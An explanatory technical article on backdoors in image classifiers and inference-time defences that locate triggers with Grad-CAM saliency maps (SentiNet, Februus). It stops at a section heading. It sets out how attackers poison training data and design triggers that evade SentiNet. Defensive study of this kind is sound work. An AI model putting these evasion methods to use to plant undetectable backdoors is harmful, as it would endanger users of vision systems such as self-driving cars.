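# Locating and removing backdoor triggers in images at inference time with saliency maps

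## Image backdoors and saliency maps

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "speed limit". Most classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training program adjusts the weights until the network labels many example pictures correctly. A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in the network, during training or by editing the weights, and that appears only when the picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be as simple as a sticker. The network works normally on pictures without it.

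A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of a picture contributed to a network's prediction. Researchers developed these maps to explain what networks do, and since 2018 they have also used them to defend against backdoors. If a small sticker decides the label, the heatmap should be hottest at the sticker. A program in front of the network can then cut out that spot and repaint the hole before the network gives its final label. This defence processes each picture at inference time, when the network is already in use.

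### How an attacker plants a backdoor

Most later work starts from the method in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017). The attacker copies some of the training pictures, stamps the trigger on the copies, changes their labels to a chosen class (the target class), and trains the network on the mixture without changing its design. The network learns the real classes from the clean pictures and learns to associate the trigger with the target class from the stamped ones.

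Gu and colleagues put backdoors in a detector that sorts US traffic signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. Their triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about as large as a Post-it note on the sign. The three backdoored networks labelled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs bearing their triggers as speed-limit signs. On clean pictures their average accuracy was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real yellow Post-it stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

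The victim pays another party to train a network or downloads a ready-made one. A careful user checks its accuracy on pictures the supplier has never had, but none of them contains the trigger, so the network passes. Retraining does not reliably help either. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored US network to recognize Swedish signs, the retrained network was 74.9% accurate on clean pictures and only 61.6% accurate on pictures with the trigger.

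The attack still works in recent experiments. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) used a 2 × 2 pixel trigger to poison 5% of the training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The model assigned every test picture with the trigger to the target class, while its accuracy on clean pictures was 88.41%, against 88.48% without the attack. The attack also works without a deep network. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) stamped a 3 × 3 pixel white square on pictures of handwritten digits and of clothing, and trained three older and simpler kinds of classifier on them. The trigger worked on 96.67% to 100% of the test pictures, and accuracy on clean digits changed by at most 1.15 percentage points.

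### The stamping formula

Stamping a trigger on a picture is a simple calculation for each pixel:

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * t

Here x is the clean picture, t is a picture of the trigger at the same size, x' is the result, and the star means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask m is an array over the picture that marks where the trigger goes. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) gives a version for BadNets in which m is 1 at the trigger and 0 elsewhere.

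For example, a photograph of a stop sign might be 224 × 224 pixels, with a 32 × 32 yellow sticker near the lower right corner. The mask is 1 on the sticker's 1,024 pixels and 0 on the other 49,152, so the sticker covers about 2% of the picture.

A mask can also hold values between 0 and 1. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) describes the use of such a soft mask in Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method that searches a network for backdoors by reconstructing possible triggers. With a mask value of m = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 180 under a trigger pixel of brightness 255 becomes 0.8 × 180 + 0.2 × 255 = 195, a change that is easy to overlook. An attacker who sets m to 0.2 at every pixel gets a faint trigger across the whole image, so there is no small region to cut out.

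The formula also shows why removing the trigger does not fully repair the image. Where m is 1, the term with x vanishes, so nothing of the original pixel is left in x'. A defender who knew the exact outline of the sticker would still have to guess what was behind it. Filling a removed region with plausible content inferred from the rest of the picture is called inpainting. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) presents a defence that removes the suspect region and inpaints it, and reports that removal without inpainting reduced the network's performance by up to 10%.

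### Rejecting an image or repairing it

At inference the defender has a network that may contain a backdoor and sees one picture at a time. The defender does not know what the trigger looks like or which class is the target, and has no access to the poisoned training data. Other assumptions differ between defences. A defender with white-box access can read the network's weights and gradients, while one with black-box access sees only its predictions. Some defences also need clean pictures. Doan and colleagues use unlabelled ones. The method in *Kill it with FIRE* (Ahlers, Passon and colleagues, 2026) needs only about 100, but it also needs another program to flag the suspicious pictures first. Yu and colleagues assume black-box access and no clean pictures from the task.

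Guo and colleagues distinguish three policies. The defender can reject a picture that a detector flags, try to remove the trigger from a flagged picture, or process every picture as if it had a trigger. The last policy needs no detector, but it puts every clean picture at risk of damage.

Rejecting a suspicious image is enough when refusal does little harm. A door that opens by face recognition, for example, can stay shut until the camera takes another photograph. Doan and colleagues and Ahlers and colleagues both argue for repair using the example of a self-driving car approaching a stop sign with a sticker on it. The car cannot ignore the sign, so the classifier must recover the label "stop" quickly. Some repair methods are too slow for this. Ahlers and colleagues timed ZIP, which restores pictures with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise step by step), at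 1.4 to 1.5 seconds per picture on a data-centre graphics processor. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 20 metres in that time. Ahlers and colleagues' own method, which corrects the network's internal activations rather than the picture, took 12 to 26 milliseconds.

### Three measures of success

The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network classifies as the target class. Guo and colleagues compute it only on images from outside the target class, since if the target is "speed limit", a speed-limit sign with a sticker would get that label anyway. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on images without a trigger, with the defence running. Restored accuracy, which Yu and colleagues call poison accuracy, is the share of triggered images that the network classifies correctly after the defence has acted.

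The attack success rate alone can be misleading because it does not measure how many images are classified correctly. Suppose two defences each process 100 stickered stop signs. After the first, the network labels 92 of them "stop", 3 "speed limit" and 5 something else. After the second, it labels 42 "stop", 3 "speed limit" and 55 something else. The attack success rate is 3% in both cases, but restored accuracy is 92% with the first defence and 42% with the second. Painting every image solid grey would reduce the attack success rate to zero, provided the network did not assign grey images to the target class.

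Real defences show the same gap. Yu and colleagues tested several on images of German traffic signs in 43 classes, with a small BadNets trigger. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture and pads the edges. DataElixir uses a diffusion model to repair only the pictures its detector flags. SemPurify blurs the picture, then restores it with an image generator guided by a description of the original.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Restored accuracy |
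|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.31% | 100.00% | 5.70% |
| ShrinkPad | 41.84% | 3.30% | 41.78% |
| DataElixir | 94.38% | 2.49% | 41.73% |
| ZIP | 89.85% | 3.63% | 88.34% |
| SemPurify | 93.44% | 0.39% | 92.77% |

ShrinkPad damages clean and triggered images alike, so the problem shows in its clean accuracy. DataElixir's weakness is harder to see because it beats ZIP on both clean accuracy and attack success rate, yet ZIP restores more than twice as many triggered signs. (The 5.70% without a defence most likely consists of signs that already belonged to the target class.) The ranking deserves some caution because Yu and colleagues developed SemPurify and ran DataElixir without its usual retraining of the network, but the gap between the columns does not depend on the ranking.

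*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), lists attack success rate, clean accuracy, detection rates and running time among the common measures. It does not list restored accuracy, the share of triggered images that get their true label back.

### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

A defence has to find the trigger before it can repair the picture. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the saliency method that Februus uses. SentiNet, another defence, uses the same method and tests whether a salient region also controls how other images are classified when it is pasted onto them. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional networks, which slide small filters over the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern occurs. Early layers respond to edges and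 patches of colour, and later ones respond to parts of objects. The final layers turn the last feature maps into one score per class. Grad-CAM usually works on the last convolutional layer, where the maps respond to meaningful parts and still record where those parts are.

A toy network with two 2 × 2 feature maps illustrates the calculation. Each cell corresponds to a quarter of the stop-sign photograph. Map 1 responds to yellow squares and map 2 to white letters on red. The sticker is in the bottom right quarter, and the network predicts "speed limit".

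Grad-CAM starts with y, the predicted class's score before the network converts scores into probabilities. It computes the gradient of y with respect to every number in every feature map, which measures how fast y changes as that number increases. For example, the gradients might be 0.8, 1.2, 1.0 and 1.0 for the four cells of map 1, and −0.6, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.5 for those of map 2.

The next step averages the gradients of each map into a single weight:

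αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

Aₖ(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of map k, and Z is the number of cells. Map 1 gets the weight 1.0 because more of the yellow square raises the speed-limit score, and map 2 gets −0.5 because more white lettering lowers it.

Grad-CAM then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps cell by cell, and sets negative results to zero, an operation known as ReLU:

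L(i, j) = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j) )

| Quarter of the picture | Map 1 | Map 2 | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | −1.0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 4 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative cells because these probably belong to other classes. In the toy case they belong to "stop", since the lettering in the top half of the picture is evidence for that class. Grad-CAM can produce a heatmap for "stop" from the same picture. If the weights for that class are −0.5 and 1.0, the four cells become 3, 2, 0.5 and 0, and the heat moves to the top half.

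The weighted sum has an exact meaning in one common design. Suppose the rest of the network only averages each map and adds the averages, multiplied by fixed weights wₖ. Then

y = Σₖ wₖ (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ Aₖ(i, j) = Σᵢⱼ Σₖ (wₖ/Z) Aₖ(i, j)

The gradient is wₖ/Z at every cell of map k, so its average, αₖ, is also wₖ/Z, and the weighted sum at a cell is exactly what that cell adds to the score. With more layers between the maps and the score, gradients differ from cell to cell, as they do in the toy network. Averaging discards those differences, so the heatmap is an approximation.

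Grad-CAM then enlarges the small grid to the size of the picture by interpolating between neighbouring cells, and a threshold turns the heatmap into a mask. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when they drew boxes around objects. In the toy case, ignoring interpolation, that cut-off is 0.15 × 4.0 = 0.6, so the mask covers only the bottom right quarter. At 10%, the cut-off would be 0.4 and the mask would also cover the bottom left quarter, so a defence would remove half of the picture to get rid of a sticker that covers 2% of it. Doan and colleagues let the defender adjust the threshold to the task.

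Grad-CAM takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass. Covering the image piece by piece and measuring how the prediction changes gives similar heatmaps but takes many passes. However, Grad-CAM requires white-box access because it uses the network's feature maps and their gradients.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of their backdoored traffic-sign networks, the layer that Grad-CAM uses, that were active only when the trigger was in the picture. If the feature maps of such neurons have a large positive weight for the target class, they produce a hot spot at the trigger.

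However, the hot spot is blurry. In VGG and AlexNet, two widely used networks of the time, the last convolutional layer has a grid of 14 × 14 cells. On a 224 × 224 pixel picture, each cell stands for a 16 × 16 pixel square. The 32 × 32 pixel sticker fills exactly four cells if its edges line up with the grid. If they do not line up in either direction, it touches nine cells, which cover 2.25 times its area. An 8 × 8 pixel sticker would fill a quarter of one cell. Interpolation makes the heatmap look smooth but adds no detail about where the trigger ends.

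### What the defences assume about the trigger

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, built their defence on three properties of an attack, and other defences rely on them in different combinations:

- The trigger is localized: it occupies one small, connected part of the picture.
- It dominates the prediction, so that it outweighs the real object and stands out in a saliency map.
- It is input-agnostic: the same trigger works on any image the attacker adds it to.

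In the stamping formula, a trigger is localized if m is zero outside one small area, and input-agnostic if the attacker can use the same t for every x. Dominance is a property of the network that comes from training, so it does not appear in the formula.

Cutting out a region and repainting it requires a trigger that is localized and dominant. The trigger does not also have to be input-agnostic, meaning that it works on other images, although Doan and colleagues designed Februus with input-agnostic triggers in mind. SentiNet depends on all three properties because it pastes the suspect region onto other images and counts how often the model then gives them the same prediction as the original image.

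The pasting step is useful because a heatmap alone cannot show whether a picture contains a trigger. The white lettering on an ordinary stop sign is compact, like a sticker, and may well dominate the prediction, so Grad-CAM can highlight it in the same way. A threshold does not separate the two cases, because it is set relative to the hottest point of each heatmap, and a clean picture's heatmap has one too.

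In the original stop-sign attack, Gu and colleagues used a sticker to make a classifier label stop signs as speed limits, and they tested the attack only on stop signs. Their results do not show whether the trigger is input-agnostic, for example whether the same sticker would make the classifier label a warning sign as a speed limit.

Chou and colleagues argue that an attacker cannot easily give up one property and keep the others. When they made a malicious region less salient to hide it from SentiNet, it stopped working on most other pictures. Those tests used adversarial patches, which are patterns optimized to fool a network without a backdoor. An attacker who controls training has more freedom, because the network can learn to respond to almost any pattern, including one that changes from picture to picture. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that defences built for stickers often fail against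 triggers that are blended into the picture, scattered over it, or different for each image.

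## SentiNet: testing whether a salient region takes over other images

SentiNet checks each incoming image for a small region that works like a trigger. Chou and colleagues, at Stanford University and the CISPA research centre in Germany, published it in 2018 and revised it in 2020. They designed it for both backdoor triggers and adversarial patches, because an attacker can reuse either on almost any image.

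SentiNet pastes the salient region onto other images to test whether it changes their classification too. A sticker that makes the model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign should do the same on most other images, while the lettering of an ordinary stop sign will seldom make the model classify a warning sign as a stop sign. SentiNet's other steps prepare for this test or are used to interpret its result.

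Besides white-box access, SentiNet needs a set of clean images, but no retraining or examples of earlier attacks. Chou and colleagues used 100 clean images in each experiment and note that such test images often come with the network. A defender who distrusts the supplier would have to collect them elsewhere.

### Isolating the suspect region

A Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class often covers more than the trigger. In one face-recognition network, the heatmap for the attacker's class covered both the trigger in the corner and the person's face. Pasting both onto another picture would test the face along with the trigger and hide much of the picture underneath. SentiNet therefore tries to identify what else is in the original picture and remove it from the mask.

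SentiNet begins with selective search, an algorithm that divides a picture into regions along its edges and patterns. It runs the network on each region separately and records the class and the confidence. It then excludes the class that the network gave the whole picture and keeps the k remaining classes with the highest confidence as proposals. Most regions of a stickered stop sign contain no part of the sticker, so "stop" should be among the proposals. In a shorter version of the paper from 2020, Chou and colleagues recommend setting k slightly above the number of classes in a typical picture. They set it to 2 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, because its pictures contain about 1.5 classes on average.

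SentiNet then computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for the predicted class and one for each proposed class. It turns each heatmap into a mask by keeping everything above 15% of that heatmap's maximum. Finally, it subtracts each proposed class's mask from the predicted class's mask, which removes the area they share.

The toy stop-sign heatmaps from the previous section illustrate the subtraction. At the looser threshold of 10%, the "speed limit" mask covers both bottom quarters of the picture, and the "stop" mask covers both top quarters and the bottom left one. Subtracting the "stop" mask from the "speed limit" mask leaves the bottom right quarter, where the sticker is.

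Subtraction can work well because a trigger often lowers the scores of the classes the attacker did not choose. Grad-CAM keeps only positive evidence, so the heatmaps for those classes tend to avoid the trigger. But if a proposed class's heatmap overlaps the trigger, subtraction removes part of the trigger from the mask. The 2020 version also keeps the unsubtracted mask as a candidate, so setting k to 2 gives three masks to test.

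The choice of saliency method affected both precision and whether the trigger could be detected at all. Class activation mapping, an older method, requires the defender to change the network's final layers. When Chou and colleagues tried it on the backdoored face network, removing those layers also made the trigger undetectable. Grad-CAM leaves the network and its backdoor unchanged.

According to Guo and colleagues, SentiNet assumes that the trigger is small and local, with a recognizable edge. The edge matters because selective search divides the image along edges.

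### Two numbers from the transplant

SentiNet pastes the suspect region onto each clean test picture, in the position it had in the original:

z' = (1 − M) * z + M * x

Here z is a clean test picture, x is the suspect picture and M is the mask. This is the attacker's stamping formula with x in place of the trigger. SentiNet runs the network on all the pasted pictures and counts a picture as taken over if it gets the label that the network gave to x.

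A high count does not prove that the region is a trigger. A region that covers most of a picture will change its label even if it shows an ordinary object, because little else is left to classify. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) note a related problem in *Beyond Small Patches*. When a defence erases a region instead of pasting it, the prediction can change because the region contained the real object.

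SentiNet controls for covering by repeating the transplant with the content removed. It fills the mask with an inert pattern s, such as random noise, to which the network responds only weakly:

z'' = (1 − M) * z + M * s

SentiNet then averages the network's confidence over these pictures. If the average is high, the network can still classify what remains without the covered area. If it is low, the region hides so much that any content there would have disrupted the prediction. The average doesn't depend on whether the network's labels are right, only on its confidence, so it indirectly measures how much of the picture remains usable.

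The following numbers are invented. They show the two results for three regions, each pasted onto 100 clean pictures of road signs.

| Region | Pictures taken over | Average confidence with noise in the region |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow sticker (trigger) | 96 | 0.93 |
| White lettering of a stop sign (small, harmless) | 8 | 0.92 |
| Whole stop sign filling most of the picture (large, harmless) | 88 | 0.30 |

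Only the trigger sticker has both a high count and a high confidence, because it changes the label of nearly every picture while covering very little of it. The whole stop sign has nearly as high a count, but its confidence is lower because it covers more of each picture. The lettering has a confidence about as high as the sticker's, but it changes fewer labels.

### Drawing the boundary from clean pictures

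SentiNet still needs a rule for deciding when the numbers are high enough to indicate an attack. Chou and colleagues rejected fixed thresholds because it is hard to choose them and to decide which number should count for more. They also rejected an ordinary classifier trained on clean and attacked pictures, since a defender who has never seen an attack has no attacked pictures, and instead chose a rule that uses only clean ones.

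SentiNet runs the pipeline on clean images and plots each as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and the number of other images taken over on the vertical axis. It divides the horizontal axis into intervals, takes the highest points in each, and fits a curve to them by non-linear least squares. Nearly all clean images lie below this curve. For those above it, SentiNet computes the distance to the curve with a numerical optimizer and derives a margin from these distances. It flags a new image if its point lies above the curve by more than the margin.

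In the invented example, suppose the curve is a straight line where the share of pictures taken over equals 1.2 minus the confidence, and the margin is 0.05. The lettering's share is 0.08, far below the line's value of 0.28 at the lettering's confidence of 0.92. The whole sign's share is 0.88, just below the line's value of 0.90 at the sign's confidence of 0.30. The sticker's share is 0.96, well above the line's value of 0.27 at the sticker's confidence of 0.93. The sticker's shortest distance from the line is (0.96 − 0.27)/√2, or about 0.49, which is nearly ten times the margin, so SentiNet flags only the sticker.

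The rule produces some false alarms even on the clean pictures used to fit the curve. The margin is an average of distances, so at least one of these pictures lies beyond it unless the distances are all equal. The rule also misses large triggers, because they hide most of the test picture, as large harmless objects do.

Instead of just rejecting a flagged image, a system could fill the suspect region with the inert pattern and report the label that the network then gives. Chou and colleagues suggest this as a possible extension, and Guo and colleagues' table of defences contains no trigger-removal result for SentiNet.

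### Detection results

Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on two backdoored networks and one ordinary network. Their detection rate counts only the attacked images that fooled the network, so a failed trigger does not count as a miss.

The face-recognition network came from other researchers, who had planted the backdoor by editing its weights and briefly retraining it. A square trigger in the bottom right corner made the network identify a person as the actor A.J. Buckley. Chou and colleagues added the trigger to 400 photographs of faces. The attack worked on 368 of them, and SentiNet detected 365 of those. It also flagged one of 400 clean faces when the inert pattern was random noise, and two when it was a checkerboard. This suggests that the choice between these two patterns matters little, at least for this network.

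The road-sign network was one of the detectors Gu and colleagues built for their original backdoor experiments. Chou and colleagues cropped 145 stop signs from street photographs and placed the yellow-flower trigger just below the word "stop". The trigger fooled the network on 134 of them, and SentiNet detected 114 of these, or 85%. It also flagged 19 of the 145 clean stop signs, or 13.1%. A car that didn't act on flagged images would therefore fail to act on about one in eight ordinary stop signs.

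The third network, trained on ImageNet, had no backdoor. Chou and colleagues attacked it with an adversarial patch, published by other researchers in 2017, that makes the network classify pictures as toasters. They placed the patch at random positions on 400 photographs, covering about a quarter of each. It fooled the network on 338, and SentiNet detected 333 of those. SentiNet also wrongly flagged about 4.8% of clean pictures.

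Two patches in one picture are in principle harder to detect, because SentiNet's basic design assumes a single malicious object. Together, the patches fooled the network on 369 of 400 pictures. The paper's text reports that SentiNet detected 368 of these attacks (99.7%), while its table gives a detection rate of 99.2%. At either rate, adding the second patch did not help the attacker evade detection. The masks covered substantial parts of both patches 97.4% of the time.

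Chou and colleagues also printed the toaster patch and filmed it next to a banana from various angles. The network recognized the banana in all 610 frames without the patch and misclassified all 541 frames with it. SentiNet detected the patch in 93.7% of the frames that contained it and accepted 90.2% of the clean ones. These rates are lower than for the digital patch, but a camera provides many frames of the same scene. With a majority vote over every ten frames, SentiNet accepted the whole clean video and rejected the whole attacked one. The researchers filmed only this adversarial patch, not a backdoor trigger.

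| Test | Attacked pictures that fooled the network | Detected | Clean pictures passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, random noise | 368 of 400 | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Faces, checkerboard | 368 of 400 | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Road signs | 134 of 145 | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| ImageNet, one patch | 338 of 400 | 98.5% | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, two patches | 369 of 400 | 99.2% | 95.3% |
| Filmed patch | 541 of 541 frames | 93.7% | 90.2% |

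The paper's headline result is an average detection rate of 96.22%, with 95.36% of clean pictures passing. These are the means of the first five rows:

(99.2 + 99.2 + 85.0 + 98.5 + 99.2) / 5 = 96.22

(99.8 + 99.5 + 86.9 + 95.3 + 95.3) / 5 = 95.36

The averages count the face network, SentiNet's best case, twice and leave out the filmed test. Using only the random-noise result for the face network and including the filmed test gives 95.12% and 93.50%. The difference is small, but three of those five tests involve adversarial patches rather than backdoors. For the two backdoored networks alone, the averages are 92.1% and 93.4%, which combine a nearly perfect result with a mediocre one.

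### Why road signs were harder

Chou and colleagues attribute the weaker road-sign result to coarse heatmaps. Grad-CAM used a 12 × 12 grid in the road-sign network and a 16 × 16 grid in the face network, so each road-sign cell covered about 1.8 times as large a share of the picture. A coarser mask is more likely to include parts of the sign around the flower, which are then copied onto the test pictures with it and can change both how many pictures are taken over and the confidence. Their plot fits this explanation, since the points for clean and attacked road signs are widely scattered and some of each fall on the wrong side of the boundary, while the points for faces form two tight groups.

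They did not test the explanation by changing the grid, and the backdoor itself may also have contributed. *Demon in the Variant* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) measured how well a trigger works on classes the attacker did not poison. They stamped a small box on 200 pictures from one class of German traffic signs, relabelled them as the target class and trained a network on the result. The trigger worked on 99.6% of pictures from the poisoned class but on only 54.6% of pictures across all classes. The overall figure rose to 67.1% with 2,000 poisoned pictures from that one class, and to 95.8% with 2,000 spread over ten classes.

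If the flower backdoor came only from poisoned stop signs, it may have worked unevenly on other signs. SentiNet would then have counted fewer images as taken over, even with a perfect mask. It still detected 85% of the working attacks, which suggests that the flower also worked on many other signs.

Road signs themselves do not seem to be the difficulty. Tang and colleagues ran SentiNet on their own traffic-sign network with a conventional trigger that works on pictures of every class. When they set the threshold to detect 95% of triggered pictures, SentiNet flagged only 0.08% of clean ones. On CIFAR-10 it flagged no clean pictures. These results are better than Chou and colleagues' own, even though Tang and colleagues were promoting a rival detector.

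### Running time

Chou and colleagues report that SentiNet takes 2.5 seconds per picture, but this figure is partly an estimate. They timed its parts on a VGG network, using a Tesla K80 graphics processor for everything except selective search. Selective search took about 2 seconds, Grad-CAM took 0.4 seconds, and running the pasted test pictures through the network took about 2.5 seconds. These measured times add up to about 4.9 seconds.

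The lower total depends on better software cutting the last part to 0.1 seconds. Chou and colleagues blame their software for most of the delay and expect an efficient run to take between 0.04 and 0.1 seconds, however many pictures it contains. That estimate is optimistic because, with three masks, 100 test pictures and two fillings for each mask, the network has to classify 600 pictures for every picture that arrives.

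Even at the optimistic figure of 2.5 seconds, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 35 metres before the detector finished. Chou and colleagues consider the delay acceptable for face recognition but possibly impractical for autonomous driving. They state in their introduction that detection takes three times as long as normal inference on systems with several graphics processors, and Guo and colleagues repeat this figure. The detailed timings imply a larger factor, since 2.5 seconds is 25 times as long as a 0.1-second inference run.

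Selective search takes about three quarters of the 2.5 seconds. Neural networks can find regions in as little as 0.02 seconds per picture, but an attacker can manipulate them to control the regions' position and size. Sliding a fixed window over the picture saves time only if the window is large, and a large window is more likely to contain several classes. Chou and colleagues kept selective search because it was the best compromise they knew between speed, precision and resistance to attack.

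### Triggers that do not take over other pictures

Guo and colleagues point out that SentiNet implicitly assumes the backdoor works on images of any class. An attacker who controls the training data can break this assumption even with a trigger that is small, visible and easy to find.

Tang and colleagues showed how to train a network to respond to a trigger only in pictures from one source class. Besides the usual poisoned pictures from that class, the attacker adds "cover" pictures, which contain the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. In their example, a trigger makes a face-recognition system identify one dishonest system administrator as the chief executive, but the system still correctly identifies anyone else who wears it.

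A few cover pictures are enough to make the trigger work mostly on the source class. Tang and colleagues tested this on German traffic signs, with a training set that contained 2% poisoned pictures and 0.1% cover pictures. The trigger worked on 97.0% of pictures from the source class and 12.1% of those from other classes. With 1% cover pictures, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%.

If 100 test pictures come equally from the 43 classes of traffic sign, only two or three belong to the source class. At the rates for 1% cover pictures, the trigger would take over about two of those and between four and five of the rest. SentiNet's count would then be about seven, roughly the same as for the harmless lettering in the invented example.

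Tang and colleagues tested SentiNet against this attack with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images of traffic signs. They gave the defender an advantage by supplying the exact trigger region, so inaccurate trigger masks could not explain poor results. For clean images, they used the centre, where the sign usually is. The table shows the share of clean images SentiNet flagged when its threshold was set to detect a given share of triggered images.

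| Data and trigger | False alarms at 95% detection | False alarms at 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, trigger works on all classes | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| Traffic signs, trigger works on one class | 82.6% | 83.6% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger works on all classes | 0% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10, trigger works on one class | 85.9% | 93.3% |

Against a trigger tied to one class, SentiNet is only slightly better than flagging pictures at random. Randomly flagging 95% of all pictures would also detect 95% of the triggered ones, but it would wrongly flag 95% of the clean ones. The traffic-sign result is especially damaging because a better saliency map would not have helped.

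A defender might respond by counting, separately for each class, how many pictures the region takes over, since a trigger tied to "stop" should still take over other stop signs. This would need many more test pictures. Using 100 for each of 43 classes would require 4,300, and SentiNet uses each one twice per mask. Tang and colleagues tried a similar idea on STRIP, a detector that blends the incoming picture with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays stable. When they blended only with pictures from the source class, false alarms at 95% detection fell from 75.4% to 54.2%, which is still too many. The idea might work better for SentiNet, because pasting a small region damages the test picture less than blending does, but Tang and colleagues report no such test.

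Even a separate count for each class would miss triggers that work on only a single picture. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that patches made for specific pictures may be a problem for SentiNet, and suggest looking for anomalies in the network's internal activity instead of counting changed labels. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, built a backdoor whose trigger differs from picture to picture. A separate network hides a short string of text in each picture as faint noise that depends on the picture. They argue that defences based on saliency maps need a region that has the same effect across different pictures, and that no such region exists if the trigger changes with each picture.

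A pattern made for one picture evades the transplant test in principle only if the network accepts it on that picture and ignores it on others, because the test would catch a pattern that also activated the backdoor elsewhere. Li and colleagues' trigger also covers the whole picture, so SentiNet would have trouble with it at the heatmap stage, before any pasting. They compared Grad-CAM heatmaps but did not run the transplant test.

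A backdoor can also spread its wrong predictions evenly over many classes instead of using a fixed target class. *CUBA* (2025) describes such an attack, which changed 99.8% of predictions on CIFAR-10. SentiNet counts only the pasted pictures that get the same label as the suspect picture, so on a ten-class task it would count only about one picture in ten as taken over, even if the trigger transferred perfectly. *CUBA* again tested SentiNet only by comparing heatmaps, and reported no detection or false-alarm rates. The heatmaps looked very similar for clean and triggered pictures, as expected, because this trigger, too, is spread over the whole picture. This confirms a weakness in how SentiNet finds the region but does not test the pasting step.

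## Februus: removing the suspect region and repainting it

Februus removes the most salient region of every image and repaints the hole, without testing whether the image contains a trigger. Doan and colleagues at the University of Adelaide borrowed SentiNet's use of Grad-CAM but left out its transplant test. They named the method after the Roman god of purification and presented it at a computer security conference in 2020.

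A backdoored network can stay in use if a program removes every trigger from pictures before they reach it, and the defender does not need to know which pictures had one. Februus always returns a label, unlike SentiNet, which rejected some clean stop signs. But Februus also cuts the most informative region out of clean pictures, so its accuracy on them depends on how well it replaces what it removed.

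Each picture goes through five steps:

1. The classifier labels the picture as it arrived.
2. Grad-CAM computes a heatmap for that label, and Februus scales it so that the hottest point is 1.
3. Februus covers everything above a threshold with a neutral grey.
4. A second network repaints the grey area.
5. The classifier labels the repainted picture, and this label is the final answer.

Besides white-box access, the defender needs many clean images to train the repainting network. Doan and colleagues designed Februus for triggers that an attacker could physically place in a scene, such as a sticker on a sign or a badge on a shirt.

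### Setting the threshold

The toy stop-sign network illustrates the third step. With the sticker in place, the heatmap for "speed limit" had the values 0, 0, 0.5 and 4.0 in the four quarters of the picture. After scaling, these become 0, 0, 0.125 and 1, so any threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes only the bottom right quarter, where the sticker is.

Suppose the network correctly classifies a clean stop sign as "stop", and the heatmap for that class is the one from the toy network, with values 3, 2, 0.5 and 0. These scale to 1, 0.67, 0.17 and 0. At a threshold of 0.7, Februus removes the top left quarter, including part of the lettering. At 0.5, it also removes the top right quarter. A lower threshold is more likely to cover a whole trigger, but it also removes more of the real object from a clean image.

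Doan and colleagues choose the threshold once for each task, before deployment. They run Februus on clean test pictures and pick the threshold that removes the largest region while lowering accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. Suppose a classifier is 97.0% accurate without Februus, and with it is 96.4% accurate at a threshold of 0.8, 95.3% at 0.7 and 93.8% at 0.6. The defender would choose 0.7. The paper's experiments used thresholds of 0.7 for small photographs and for faces, 0.8 for German traffic signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones.

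All of these thresholds are far above SentiNet's 15%. SentiNet can use a low threshold because it subtracts the heatmaps of other classes afterwards. Februus does no subtraction and relies on the high threshold to avoid removing the rest of the object.

Because the defender has no triggered pictures to test, the rule can only measure how much of a clean picture can be removed without harming classification, not how much Februus must remove to disable a trigger. Whether the grey area covers the trigger therefore depends on the attacker's choice of trigger and on the heatmap.

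The rule also requires labels, because measuring a fall in accuracy takes test pictures with known classes. Doan and colleagues assume that the defender has such a set. They present Februus as a defence that needs no costly labelled data, which is true of the repainting network but not of this rule.

### Why a grey box is not enough

Doan and colleagues report a loss of up to 10% when the removed region is not repainted, partly because the classifier loses evidence it needs. Grad-CAM picks out whatever most strongly supports the predicted class. On a clean picture that is often what identifies the object, so removing it usually does more damage than removing a random box of the same size. The box left behind is also unlike anything in the training pictures, so the classifier has not learned to ignore the irrelevant activity that its straight edges and flat colour produce in the feature maps.

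Repainting deals with the second problem by replacing the box with content that looks natural. It can deal with the first problem only where the surrounding image shows what is missing.

### How the repainting network learns

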